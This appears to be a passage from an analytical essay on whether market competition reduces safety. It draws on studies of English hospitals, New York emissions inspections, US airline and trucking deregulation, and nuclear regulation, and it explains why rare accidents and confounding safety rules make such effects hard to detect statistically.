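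They adjusted for patients' age and sex, local male unemployment, and hospital size and teaching status. But areas with many hospitals are mostly inner cities, where people tend to be poorer and sicker, and the adjustments may not have captured all of this. Another measure they used, the share of local people who could reach more than 20 trusts, mostly separates London from everywhere else, and its effect was often not statistically significant with some of the controls for hospital size. They also counted all heart-attack deaths among people aged 55 and over, in and out of hospital, in nearly 8,000 small areas. More competition was associated with more deaths in most of these areas, but with fewer in the most competitive fifth.

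A later study, *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003), deals better with the problem of sicker cities. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it. If poverty alone explained the higher death rates, the gap between competitive and uncompetitive areas should not have followed these changes in policy. *Competition and Quality* uses data from 1991 to 1999 and finds that the gap was widest around 1995, when competition was at its height. It also calculates that the extra deaths over the whole period more than cancelled the gains from better medical technology, a much bolder claim than the small effect in the first study.

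In the journal version, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) add that competition shortened waiting times. Hospitals seem to have moved effort from what buyers could not see to what they could. Patients do not compare hospitals during a heart attack, so a trust could neglect emergency care without losing contracts. The heart-attack figures alone therefore cannot show whether care as a whole got worse. The 2003 study says that hospitals may have improved planned treatment at the same time, and that overall quality could even have risen.

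### Where the argument goes beyond the evidence

People who hold this view infer that competition reduces quality that buyers cannot see and protection for people other than the buyer. The English results support the first claim, and the New York results support the second. Neither study documents a firm postponing maintenance or taking risks because it was close to bankruptcy. The argument for those two mechanisms relies on reasoning and on the disputed evidence about airline profits.

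Some advocates leave out the conditions and say that competition makes products less safe, but Propper does not draw that conclusion. Medical Xpress (2010) quoted her as saying that hospitals in the 1990s "ignored aspects of quality that are more difficult to measure", but she was arguing for competition at fixed prices. In *Healthcare competition saves lives*, she reports lower death rates where patients had more choice after the English reforms of 2006, which fixed prices. New York also fixed its prices, yet competition there seems to have made garages more lenient. When prices are fixed, firms compete on what customers want, which is to get better for patients but to get a certificate for many car owners. Airline passengers want safety but can't see most of it, so we can't tell directly from either study what to expect from airlines.

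Bennett and colleagues overstate the pollution from the 39,000 extra passes. They suggest that these cars emitted as much as a million additional cars would, assuming each was about 20 times as dirty as the average. But 20 times 39,000 is closer to 800,000, and the passes came over four years, so the figure for any one year would be about 200,000. It is also unclear whether the cars were that dirty, because the computer is designed to catch faults before they become severe. Bennett and colleagues describe rivals matching one another's cheating as a "race to the bottom", a phrase that also appears in arguments about an AI race. The phrase suggests a collapse in standards, but New York's garages still failed about 7 per cent of cars even with competition.

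Bennett and colleagues raise the possibility that having fewer firms would be better in markets where customers want the rules broken, but their study doesn't show this. They also suggest stricter enforcement or better testing technology. Their comparison of cars gives some support to this alternative, because extra rivals made no measurable difference for cars from 2001 onwards, which were harder to pass dishonestly.

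More rivals do not necessarily lead to more misconduct, even where inspection is weak. In Thanassoulis's (2022) theoretical model of firms that face ethical dilemmas, a market of many small firms is not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising in a niche, or if the dilemma provokes an emotional response. That response is probably weaker in a mechanic who erases a fault code, which leaves strangers breathing slightly dirtier air, than in an engineer who signs off a cracked turbine blade and can picture the passengers.

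## Too few accidents to detect an effect

Several of the airline studies described above found no significant change in accidents after deregulation. A significant change is one larger than chance alone would usually produce. A study can therefore find no significant change because deregulation had little effect, or because there were too few accidents to detect a larger one. A reader who knows roughly how many accidents a study counted can work out how large an effect would have to be for the study to detect it.

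### How much luck can change a count

Suppose an airline makes 100,000 flights a year and each flight has a 1 in 50,000 chance of an accident. The airline should expect two accidents a year, but it won't have exactly two every year. If an accident on one flight doesn't make an accident on another more or less likely, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of k accidents in a year when the average is λ:

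P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

If an airline averages two accidents a year and the number follows a Poisson distribution, it has a 14 per cent chance of having no accidents in a given year and a 5 per cent chance of having five or more. It could have none one year and five the next without becoming any less careful.

In her 1987 paper, Rose says large American carriers had 15 to 25 accidents a year in the preceding years. If the counts followed a Poisson distribution with an average of 20, their standard deviation would be the square root of 20, or about 4.5, and most would fall between 15 and 25 even if the risk never changed.

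Luck matters more for a single airline. Rose notes in her 1991 survey that World Airlines had two accidents between 1981 and 1985. Its rate was more than 51 accidents per million departures, while the next highest rate among the large airlines in her sample was 12.5. With one fewer accident, its rate would have been half as high.

The Poisson model would be wrong if accidents came in clusters, for instance because one bad manager caused several. The counts would then vary more than their average implies. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, checked this on 35 large airlines by comparing the variation in each airline's accidents with the number the model expected. If the model is right, the slope of that relationship should be 1. Her estimate was 0.83, close enough to 1 that chance could explain the gap. But she also found that an airline with more accidents than expected in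 one year tended to have very slightly more the next, so her margins of error may be a little too narrow.

### How many accidents a study needs

Researchers usually want a study to have 80 per cent power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size, and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The required sample is easy to calculate for Poisson counts, because the square root of such a count has a standard deviation of about one half, whether the average is 20 or 2,000.

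Suppose a researcher compares two periods with the same number of flights. Each square root has a variance of one quarter, so the difference between them has a variance of one half and a standard deviation of 0.71. The researcher will call the difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 × 0.71 = 1.39. For the observed difference to pass that mark 80 per cent of the time, the true difference has to be larger by another 0.84 × 0.71 = 0.59, which makes 1.98 in all. If the first period expects N accidents and the second expects r times as many, then

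√(rN) − √N = 1.98, so N = 3.92 ÷ (√r − 1)².

For a doubling, r is 2 and √2 − 1 is 0.414, so N is 3.92 ÷ 0.414², or about 23. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives the same formula but rounds 3.92 up to 4. The CBU statistics Wiki's *A quick method for performing power analyses on Poisson counts* calls the square-root approach "quick and dirty" and recommends simulation for anything complicated, but the rough answer is enough to show the scale of the problem.

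The last two columns of the table show how long each period would have to be for the large American airlines, assuming 20 accidents a year, four of them fatal. The fatal figure is based on Rose's observation that no more than about one accident in five was fatal.

| Rise in the accident rate | Accidents expected in the first period | Years per period, all accidents | Years per period, fatal accidents |
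|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 23 | 1 | 6 |
| 50 per cent | 78 | 4 | 20 |
| 20 per cent | 430 | 22 | 108 |
| 5 per cent | 6,400 | 320 | 1,600 |

Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of accidents a researcher needs to detect it. A 20 per cent rise in the risk of a crash would worry most passengers, but a study with 23 accidents in the first period would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting it.

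Such a study would also tend to exaggerate a small effect if it detected one. If it counted 23 accidents in the first period, it would need at least 39 in the second, a rise of 70 per cent, for the increase to be statistically significant. A true rise of 20 per cent would therefore either go undetected, giving false reassurance, or appear more than three times as large as it was.

### What the airline samples could show

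Rose's 1990 paper covers 726 carrier-years, each one airline observed for one year, from 1957 to 1986. The average was 1.348 accidents per carrier-year, of which 0.165 were fatal. That is about 980 accidents in total, about 120 of them fatal. An average airline in her sample had a fatal accident about once every six years and an 85 per cent chance of having none in any given year. Detecting a doubling of that airline's fatal accident rate would take about 140 years of data before the change and another 140 after it. Using all accidents instead of only fatal ones would reduce this to 17 years on each side.

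Rose had just enough data to detect a link between low profits and accidents when she combined the airlines. When she split the sample into the ten years before deregulation and the ten years after, the standard errors doubled. The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth by chance, so an effect had to be twice as large to be detected. She could not reject the hypothesis that the link was the same before and after deregulation, but with standard errors that large, she could have detected only a very large difference. The problem was worse in her 1987 paper, which used yearly totals for the whole industry. It covered so few years after 1978 that she could not rule out either that profits had no effect on accidents under deregulation or that they had the same effect as before.

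Earlier researchers had much less data. Rose describes a 1986 study in which the economist Devra Golbe compared profits and accidents among 11 of the large established airlines, called trunk carriers, once for 1963–66 and once for 1967–70. More profitable airlines had slightly more accidents, but the relationship was not significant. A rough calculation suggests that she had too few accidents to detect any but a large difference. By McKenzie's count, the major airlines averaged 46.5 accidents a year on domestic routes between 1955 and 1977, or about 186 in four years. Even if Golbe's 11 airlines had all of these, the more profitable and less profitable halves would have had only about 93 each. The less profitable half would have needed an accident rate about 45 per cent higher for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. Rose later estimated that a typical difference in profits goes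 with a difference of about 7 per cent in accidents, and detecting that between two groups would take roughly 3,000 accidents in each.

Golbe also examined yearly totals for the industry from 1952 to 1972, which gave her only 21 observations. After allowing for the number of departures and the state of the economy, she again found a positive but statistically insignificant relationship. Rose suggests that the early results may reflect the choice of airlines as well as small samples. The early studies covered only the largest airlines, and in her own data the link between profits and accidents was weak or absent among the largest. A bigger study of the same airlines might therefore also have found no significant link.

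Rose argued in 1987 that industry totals would provide "a reasonably powerful test" of changes over time, because large American carriers made well over five million flights a year. But the precision of an accident rate depends on the number of accidents, not the number of flights. McKenzie's averages imply about 280 accidents on domestic routes in 1978–90, about 50 of them fatal. Suppose a researcher knew exactly how many accidents continued regulation would have produced. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting harm, the researcher would still need a rise of about 17 per cent in all accidents or 44 per cent in fatal ones. In practice nobody knows that number exactly, so the detectable rise is larger.

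The accident record can therefore show big changes. Moses and Savage compared 1979–87 with 1970–78 and found that the accident rate of large jet airlines had fallen by 36 per cent, which is very unlikely to be due to luck. A doubling of the risk after deregulation would almost certainly have shown up too. But the record cannot distinguish no effect from a rise of 10 per cent above what would have happened anyway.

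### What zero disasters shows

For the worst events the count is often zero, and a record without a disaster is easy to over-interpret. In a hypothetical country, reactors have operated for 2,000 reactor-years under competing owners with no major release of radiation. If the true risk is one major release per 10,000 reactor-years, the expected number is 2,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2, and the Poisson formula gives a chance of e^(−0.2), or 82 per cent, of a clean record. If competition had made the reactors five times as dangerous, the expected number would be 1, and the chance of a clean record would still be e^(−1), or 37 per cent.

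The clean record is some evidence that the risk is low, because it is 2.2 times as likely if the risk is low as if it is high (0.82 ÷ 0.37). Someone who first thought the two equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance of the higher risk from 50 to 31 per cent, a modest change for 2,000 years of experience.

Statisticians have a short way of expressing what a clean record can exclude. If the risk in each trial is p, the chance of no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest risk still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that would produce it only 5 per cent of the time:

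(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For a small risk, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is approximately 3 ÷ n, which is known as the "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. They advised using it for more than 30 cases. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can't exclude a death rate of 3 per cent.

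For the invented reactors, the rule gives 3 ÷ 2,000, or about one disaster in 667 reactor-years, which is 15 times the true risk in the example. To show with the same confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, the country would need 30,000 reactor-years without a disaster, which would take a fleet of 100 reactors 300 years.

Comparing two kinds of owner is harder still. If competing owners and regulated utilities each have 2,000 accident-free years, both groups have the same upper limit on their accident rate, but either could be many times more dangerous than the other. Zero divided by zero is undefined, so the records alone give no estimate of the effect of competition.

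The rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk and misleads when used as an estimate. Suppose an old reactor design had one disaster in 1,000 reactor-years and a new design had none in 2,000. Comparing the observed rate for the old design (1 in 1,000) with the rule of three for the new one (1 in 667) makes the new design look more dangerous, although its record is better. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that mixing methods like this leads to incoherent comparisons. It also points out that combining several of these limits makes the result more pessimistic. If ten pumps each pass 1,000 tests, the upper limit is 3 in 1,000 for each pump, which adds up to 3 per cent. But if the pumps are identical, they have together passed 10,000 tests, so the limit is 3 in 10,000 for each pump and 0.3 per cent for all ten.

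### Four ways to learn more from few accidents

Adding firms and years gives a researcher more accidents to count. Rose's 726 carrier-years are a great improvement on Golbe's 44 in each period. But the gain depends on how many accidents the extra firms have. Rose reports that the economist William Evans studied 105 carriers from 1970 to 1987, three times as many as she did, and that his estimate of the link with profits was almost the same as hers but less precise. His sample covered 18 years, compared with her 30, and by 1970 accidents were already much less common than in the 1950s.

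This problem is worse for more recent researchers because flying has become so safe. Peter Madsen, of Brigham Young University, pooled 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012). In BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, he cites an estimate that someone who flew within the country daily would typically go 36,000 years without being killed in a crash. BYU News adds that some earlier studies found that safety improved as profits rose, while others found that it declined. It links the disagreement to the studies' looking for a straight-line relationship. Small samples could also produce this disagreement, since their estimates will often have the wrong sign by chance.

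Pooling also requires the researcher to assume that the firms are alike in relevant ways, or to adjust for the differences. Rose adjusted for the accident rate of Alaskan carriers in her sample, which was about three and a half times that of comparable airlines elsewhere. She left out commuter airlines, partly because she thought their technology and services were too different for a combined estimate to mean much. If competition began to harm safety only after 1978, an average over 1957–86 would understate the effect, because it would include two decades before the harm began.

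Counting non-fatal accidents gives a larger sample without adding any firms. Rose had about eight times as many accidents of all kinds as fatal ones, which makes an estimate of the same proportional effect nearly three times as precise (√8 = 2.8). She justified counting both by arguing that the same process seems to produce them, and that whether anyone dies is often a matter of luck. She also thought 20 accidents that killed 200 people in total indicated a less safe system than one accident that killed 200.

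The assumption could fail if competition changes how severe accidents are. An airline that cut back on evacuation drills might have no more accidents than before but more passenger deaths in each. A count of all accidents would not show this, and there would be too few fatal accidents to detect it. Incidents would give a larger sample still, at 87 per million departures compared with 3 for accidents in Rose's sample, but they have the reporting problem described earlier.

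Confidence intervals can't make up for a shortage of accidents, but they show which effects a study can't rule out. *An Unfortunate Pattern*, an article published by the Flight Safety Foundation, lists only ten major crashes of established American airlines' domestic jets between 1975 and 1989. Three happened before the deregulation act of October 1978 and seven in the eleven years after it. The rate fell by about 20 per cent, from 0.79 crashes a year to 0.63, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of more than 80 per cent to a rate nearly five times as high. "No significant change" is a correct description of these figures, but the interval shows that they can't settle whether crashes became more or less frequent after deregulation. The interval also accounts only for chance. If the comparison itself is unfair, for example because the number of flights changed, even a narrow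 interval may miss the true effect.

Bayesian estimates combine the data with prior knowledge. Suppose engineers judge from component tests that a reactor's risk of disaster is about 1 in 10,000 a year, and an analyst counts this judgement as one disaster already seen in 10,000 reactor-years. After 2,000 reactor-years without a disaster, the estimate becomes 1 in 12,000. An analyst who starts from one disaster in 1,000 reactor-years ends at 1 in 3,000. The upper limit also depends on the prior. Browne, in a published comment on the rule of three, cites a Bayesian version, 3 ÷ (n + b), where b is the weight given to prior knowledge. With b at 10,000, the limit for these hypothetical reactors falls from 1 in 667 to 1 in 4,000, but with b at 1,000 it falls only to 1 in 1,000.

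*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that priors meant to express ignorance, which some analysts prefer so that the data determine the result, are a poor choice when no events have occurred. Different "noninformative" priors can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 2,000 reactor-years without an accident, two standard ones give average risks of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year. The paper recommends using all the available information openly. It also warns that a deliberately cautious upper limit may backfire when someone uses it in a later calculation.

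This is good advice for estimating the risk of a familiar machine, since engineers know a lot about pumps and valves. It helps less with the effect of competition, because the two camps disagree in their prior beliefs about that effect. With so few disasters to learn from, neither camp would change its view much. Using the Bayesian method would at least require both to state how large an effect they expected and what evidence would change their minds.

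### A sample that could settle the airline question

The sample a researcher needs depends on the claim in dispute. Barnett and Higgins estimated that the risk of death would have been about 35 per cent lower without deregulation, which implies that deregulation raised it by about 54 per cent. To detect a rise of that size in fatal accidents, a before-and-after study would need about 68 accidents in each period, or 17 years of data at four accidents a year. The data for 1979–86 cover only eight years, so neither Barnett and Higgins nor their critics could have settled the matter by comparing the number of fatal accidents before and after deregulation.

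Detecting a 20 per cent rise in all accidents would take about 430 accidents in each period. At 20 a year, the periods would run from 1956 to 1978 and from 1978 to 2000, and no one could plausibly attribute every difference between them to deregulation. Researchers could reach that number sooner by adding airlines from other countries, but they would have to assume that deregulation had the same effect abroad and that every country counted accidents in the same way.

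A comparison group would account for some of the other changes, but the study would then need even more accidents. Difference-in-differences uses four accident counts instead of two, and chance affects all of them, so each has to be about twice as large as in a simple before-and-after study. Detecting a 20 per cent rise would then take well over 3,000 accidents, whereas Rose's 35 airlines had fewer than 1,000 in 30 years.

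## Safety rules and technology that changed at the same time

Even with data on thousands of accidents, a researcher could show only whether flying became safer or more dangerous after 1978. Explaining the change is harder, because in the same years airlines got stricter safety rules and better aircraft, and the government dismissed most of the country's air traffic controllers. Economists call this problem confounding. Another factor that affects safety changes at the same time as competition, so a simple comparison attributes the effects of both to competition.

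The deregulation act left the FAA's role in safety unchanged, as GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1987) points out. But the FAA changed how it carried out that role once it knew deregulation was coming.

### The commuter airlines

Commuter airlines flew small aircraft, mostly with propellers, on short routes to small towns. They worked under looser FAA rules (Part 135) than the large airlines (Part 121). When it became clear in early 1977 that Congress would deregulate quickly, the FAA told its staff to finish rewriting Part 135 "at top speed". The rewrite took just over 13 months from proposal to final rule, according to the FAA's *The Effect of the Airline Deregulation Act on the Level of Air Safety* (1980), an annual report to Congress. In March 1979 the agency also ordered closer surveillance of commuter airlines and larger penalties, and it asked for the maximum fine per violation to go up from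 $1,000 to $25,000.

*Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety* (Oster and Zorn, 1987) describes three main changes in the 1978 rules. Commuter pilots had to meet qualifications like those of jet pilots, maintenance procedures became more detailed, and airlines had to improve their training. The table shows passenger deaths per million boardings before and after.

| Commuter airlines by size | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | Change |
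|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.65 | 1.27 | −52% |
| Twenty largest | 0.69 | 0.67 | −3% |
| Ranked 21 to 50 | 3.27 | 1.21 | −63% |
| All smaller ones | 13.32 | 4.08 | −69% |

Oster and Zorn credit the new rules with much of the improvement. The twenty largest commuter airlines probably already did most of what the rules required, which would explain why their record barely changed. The causes of the deaths also fit this explanation. Deaths from equipment failure, pilot error and bad weather, which better maintenance and training should reduce, fell by a total of 1.47 per million boardings, slightly more than the overall improvement of 1.38.

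But many of the 1978 revisions did not apply to aircraft with nine or fewer seats, which the smallest airlines were the most likely to fly. The group with the largest improvement was therefore partly exempt from the rules credited with it. Its earlier accident rate may also have been high by chance, since a handful of crashes can dominate the record of a small group. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates accidents, counted 27 commuter accidents in the first seven months of 1975 and 27 again in the same months of 1979, but deaths doubled from 24 to 48.

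The timing offers some evidence that the rules helped. The FAA found that commuter accident rates in 1979 were much like those of the previous four years but improved markedly in 1980, as one might expect if airlines needed time to retrain pilots and change their maintenance. By 1993, the accident rate per departure was a quarter of its 1980 level, according to the NTSB, which credited the rule changes along with other steps by government and industry. The NTSB and the FAA were judging reforms they had proposed or written themselves, so their praise deserves some caution.

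The FAA tightened the rules because it expected deregulation, so the effects of the two changes are harder to separate than if they had coincided by chance. We know roughly what happened when the government opened the market and raised safety standards together, but not how the same competition would have affected commuter airlines under the old rules.

### How safe the jets would have been

Whether passengers were less safe after commuter airlines replaced jets on routes to small towns depends on how safe the jets would have been if they had stayed. Most of these routes had belonged to "local service" airlines, the smaller of the two groups of established jet carriers; the larger was the trunk airlines. The table repeats the earlier calculation per trip, which allows for the commuter airlines' fewer stops, under three assumptions about the jets' safety.

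| Assumed risk of the missing jets | Deaths per million boardings | Deaths per million trips by jet | Deaths per million trips by large commuter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local service airlines, 1970–78 | 0.65 | 1.03 | 0.87 |
| Trunk airlines, 1979–85 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Local service airlines, 1979–85 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.87 |

If the jets had stayed as dangerous as they were in the 1970s, the switch to commuter airlines made passengers slightly safer. If the jets had become as safe as those of the trunk airlines, the comparison Rose used, the switch made passengers somewhat less safe. In the last row, commuters look dozens of times more dangerous than local service airlines, but those airlines had very few deaths in those seven years, and some of that was surely luck. I think the middle row is the most reasonable, though nobody could observe how safe jets would have been on these routes.

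Commuter airlines carried 11 million passengers in 1978 and nearly 58 million in 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Straighten Up and Fly Right*. In March 1997 the government moved all scheduled aircraft with ten or more seats to the large airlines' rules, according to the accident tables in Flight Safety Foundation (2006). From then on, official statistics for "commuter" airlines covered only the smallest aircraft, so the commuter accident rates for 1990 and 2000 cover different fleets.

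### The controllers' strike and better aircraft

In August 1981 the US government dismissed air traffic controllers who had gone on strike illegally. *Transportation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1988) summarises a June 1987 conference on the safety effects of deregulating airlines and trucking. By then there were still fewer controllers than before the strike, while daily flights had risen by about 28 per cent. In a survey by the pilots' union, 40 per cent of respondents named congestion and air traffic control as their greatest safety concern.

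A shortage of controllers could make deregulation look worse than it was, but deregulation caused some of the extra traffic that made the shortage dangerous, so the two effects are not separate. Oster and Zorn found that jet accidents involving air traffic control fell from 0.26 to 0.11 per million departures, but their later period includes more than two years before the controllers' strike. The GAO also listed slow economic growth and rising fuel prices among the events that hid the full effect of deregulation.

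Moses and Savage, like Rose, attribute the fall in accidents largely to better technology. Adjusting for technology, for instance by comparing airlines whose aircraft are equally old, can distort estimates of deregulation's effect on safety, because competition may affect how often an airline replaces its aircraft. Moses and Savage describe a common belief that regulated airlines, unable to compete on fares, competed on service and bought new aircraft too early. If fare competition ended this habit, deregulation would have reduced safety partly through older aircraft, and adjusting for age would remove that harm from the estimate.

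### Trucking after 1980

American trucking went through a similar reform. From 1935 the Interstate Commerce Commission limited entry to the industry, and groups of truckers agreed on rates. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 opened the market, and the number of firms more than doubled. Critics expected price competition to make drivers speed, skip rest and put off repairs. Researchers at the Northwestern conference found some decline in maintenance and more violations of the rules on drivers' hours, but small effects on accidents. The fatal accident rate fell from 0.064 per million truck miles in 1978 to 0.054 in 1983–85.

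Several other changes affected these figures. More people wore seat belts, so more of them survived a crash. Haulage firms had to report accidents that did at least $2,000 of damage, so inflation made ever smaller accidents reportable. When the Department of Transportation corrected for inflation, reported accidents per mile had fallen by about 30 per cent between 1978 and 1985. But firms reported their own accidents and had an interest in looking safe, so the fall in deaths is the stronger evidence.

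Deregulation itself also changed where trucks drove. The old rules had forced some of them to travel through particular "gateway" cities. Once firms could choose their routes, they moved traffic to interstate highways, which have much lower accident rates than other roads. This shift was a safety benefit of ending economic regulation, but it is separate from any effect of competitive pressure on how much care firms take. A study that compares total accidents before and after 1980 measures both effects together.

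Safety regulation changed as well. A federal programme, which received more money in 1986, paid for an almost tenfold increase in roadside inspections. A 1986 law aimed to limit each driver to one licence so that states could identify and remove dangerous drivers. These measures probably explain little of the improvement up to 1985, but a researcher who followed the industry into the 1990s would have to separate their effects from those of the 1980 Act.

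### Nuclear oversight after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, equipment failures and operator errors melted part of a reactor core at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then became much stricter. The NRC required more training, changes to the design of control rooms, and new parts for cooling systems. It also carried out surprise inspections and kept some plants shut for years. It issued about one fine for every ten plants in 1979, nearly one for every two in 1980, and one per plant by 1989. By the end of 1980, every utility that ran or was building a reactor had joined a new industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected members' plants and spread good practice.

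Emergency shutdowns, in which the control rods drop automatically to stop the reaction, fell from 7.4 per plant in 1980 to 1.6 in 1990. Rust and Rothwell treat the accident as a natural experiment because it changed regulation suddenly and unexpectedly, but they think it is practically impossible to measure the effect of the stricter rules from trends over time alone. Operators were also gaining experience, and fuel rods were becoming more reliable. They leave 1980–83 out of their comparison because utilities were still installing equipment and didn't yet know how strict the regulator would be.

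All this happened well before utilities began to sell reactors to competing owners in the late 1990s. Someone who compared a sold plant's record in 2005 with its record in 1982 would credit the new owner with two decades of improvement under the old one. The plants that utilities kept are not a clean comparison group either, because many regulated owners already lost money when a reactor stood idle. During the 1980s state regulators refused to let utilities recover about $14 billion of nuclear costs from customers, and by 1992 more than 20 schemes tied utilities' income to performance, mostly to how much electricity their plants produced.

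### Heart-attack care in England

The same problem affects studies of English hospitals, although no disaster prompted the changes there. Deaths after heart attacks fell dramatically between 2002 and 2008. During that period, in 2006, a reform let hospitals compete for patients at fixed prices. Black, in *Preliminary findings on competition in healthcare should not be over-interpreted* (2011), a letter to the *British Medical Journal*, points out that deaths fell in all hospitals. At the time, the government was also introducing a national framework of care standards, a national institute was issuing treatment guidelines, and hospitals were receiving more money. Black doesn't measure how many lives each of these changes saved, but together they could easily have had a larger effect than competition.

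Comparing hospitals that faced more competition with those that faced less removes the effect of a national programme only if the programme helped both groups equally. That can mean by the same number of percentage points or by the same proportion. If the programme cut every hospital's death rate by a tenth, Northgate's rate in the invented example would fall from 12 to 10.8 per cent and Hillford's from 13 to 11.7. Hillford's fall is 0.1 percentage points larger, so a researcher who compared falls in percentage points would wrongly conclude that competition had slightly raised deaths at Northgate. A researcher who compared percentage changes would correctly find no effect.

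### What a safety floor hides

Safety rules for airlines, trucks and reactors stayed in force or became stricter when competition increased. If those rules decide how much care firms take, competition can strongly affect what firms would like to do without changing their behavior.

Suppose an airline would choose to inspect its landing gear every 300 flying hours under economic regulation and every 800 under competition. The FAA sets a maximum interval, which the airline obeys, so the actual interval is the shorter of the airline's choice and the FAA's maximum.

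| FAA maximum before | FAA maximum after | Actual interval before | Actual interval after | What a study would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 300 | 800 | Much less care |
| 500 | 500 | 300 | 500 | Somewhat less care |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | No effect |
| 500 | 250 | 300 | 250 | More care |

Competition changes what the airline wants to do in the same way in every row, and the results differ only because the rule differs. In the third row, "no effect" is correct for an airline under that rule, but it would badly mislead a government that planned to remove the rule. The fourth row resembles the situation of the smaller commuter airlines after 1978, if Oster and Zorn are right.

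The second row is close to what worried critics at the time. John Nance, a former airline pilot, argued that regulated airlines had done more than the FAA required, building up a "safety buffer". He thought competition was using up this buffer as more airlines did only the minimum. The accident record could look good for years while this happened, because trained pilots and sound aircraft last a long time. Moses and Savage thought the idea plausible but would neither accept nor reject it without better data. The argument's weakness is that almost any accident record fits it. Nance's side needed to show that airlines were cutting inspections or training back to the legal minimum, which a researcher could check.

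A safety floor also depends on enforcement. The Los Angeles Times' *Warning Signals* (1986) reported that the number of air carriers had grown from 237 to 526 since 1979. Figures in *What Deregulation Has Meant for Airline Safety* (1986), from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favoured deregulation, suggest that the number of federal inspectors meanwhile fell from 2,012 to roughly 1,300 before recovering. That would be a drop from more than eight inspectors per carrier to fewer than three, though inspectors had other duties and the two sources may not count the same things. In 1980 the NTSB had already found signs that the FAA did very little checking on the night shift, when commuter airlines did most of their maintenance.

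If inspection was this limited, the falling accident rates of the early 1980s are slightly better evidence that competition is harmless, because airlines stayed safe without much supervision. The New York garages are evidence against this, since more competitors made a measurable difference there only for cars that were easier to cheat through the test.

Supporters of airline deregulation can fairly reply that nobody proposed to abolish the FAA. The combined effect of competition and safety rules is what matters to a government that will keep and enforce those rules, and the evidence on that effect is reassuring. The evidence is much less useful where no regulator sets a minimum safety standard.

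### What statistical methods can remove

A trend line removes gradual changes, such as the steady improvement of aircraft, but not abrupt ones, such as the commuter rules or the controllers' strike.

The researcher also has to decide whether to model the effect as a single change or one that grows over time, and this choice can greatly change the estimate. McKenzie and Warner used yearly figures for 1966–85 to estimate how far deregulation reduced driving. They got 3.9 per cent when they assumed a single drop, but 1.4 per cent for each year since deregulation, or about 10 per cent after seven years, when they assumed a growing effect. Bylow and Savage (1991), in *The Effect of Airline Deregulation on Automobile Fatalities*, had only 24 yearly observations, so they allowed only a single shift in fares and flights, which they admit is a strong assumption. They estimated that driving between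 cities fell by 2.2 per cent.

Year effects, which give each year its own baseline, remove the effect of a recession that hit all airlines equally, but they also remove the effect of deregulation if it reached every airline at once. Rose could look for a break in the year effects after 1978, but that break would also include the effects of everything else that happened to the industry in those years.

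Difference-in-differences needs a comparison group, and there are only poor ones in American aviation. Regulators never controlled fares and routes in private flying, and the Heritage Foundation reports that the accident rate for private flying fell from 12.08 per 100,000 flight hours in 1978 to 8.56 in 1985. That suggests something other than deregulation was making flying safer. However, private pilots don't fly airliners or train in airline simulators, so their record is a weak guide to how safe airlines would have become without deregulation.

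In the commuter figures, the estimated effect of the 1978 rules depends heavily on which groups of airlines are compared. A researcher who thinks the rules mainly changed the smallest airlines might use the twenty largest as the comparison group. Deaths per million boardings fell by 9.24 at the smallest airlines (from 13.32 to 4.08) and by 0.02 at the largest (from 0.69 to 0.67), so the researcher would estimate that the rules reduced deaths by 9.22 per million boardings.

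Another researcher might think that deregulation mainly affected the largest commuter airlines, because they took over the jets' routes, and use the smallest as the comparison group. The same subtraction would then suggest that competition added 9.22 deaths per million boardings. This is impossible, because the largest airlines' death rate without competition would have been below zero. Comparing proportional changes avoids this problem, but competition still looks harmful. The death rate at the smallest airlines fell to 31 per cent of its earlier level. If the largest had improved as much, their rate would have been 0.21 instead of 0.67, so competition would appear to have tripled it.

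Both calculations are correct. The two researchers disagree about which airlines each reform affected, and the method can't show who is right. It is also doubtful that the two groups' death rates would have changed in the same way without the reforms, since one started almost twenty times as high as the other.

### An experiment that would separate the two

Researchers can separate the effects of competition from those of safety rules only if a government changes one without the other. Trucking nearly provided a suitable comparison. Firms that worked only within the commercial zones of cities had never faced limits on entry, and the federal rules on maintenance, licensing and working hours didn't cover them either. Moses and Savage report a belief that bad drivers and worn-out trucks ended up in these zones, but they give no accident figures and don't vouch for the claim. City driving also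 differs so much from long-distance haulage that a difference in accidents would be hard to interpret.

A better test would open the market region by region, in an order decided by lottery, while keeping the rules the same everywhere. A second lottery would assign half the regions more frequent inspections. Researchers could then compare regions with and without new competition at each level of inspection. If competition did harm only where inspections were less frequent, the extra inspections would have protected the public elsewhere. If it did no harm at either level, that would be evidence that firms had their own reasons to be careful, though the test would not show whether they would stay careful with even fewer inspections.

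Detecting a 20 per cent rise in accidents with a simple difference-in-differences requires well over 3,000 accidents, and testing whether the effect differs by that much between two inspection regimes requires about four times as many. The large airlines would take centuries to have that many. Trucking would probably have enough within a few years, but Congress opened the whole interstate market at once in 1980, so no part of it stayed closed for comparison.

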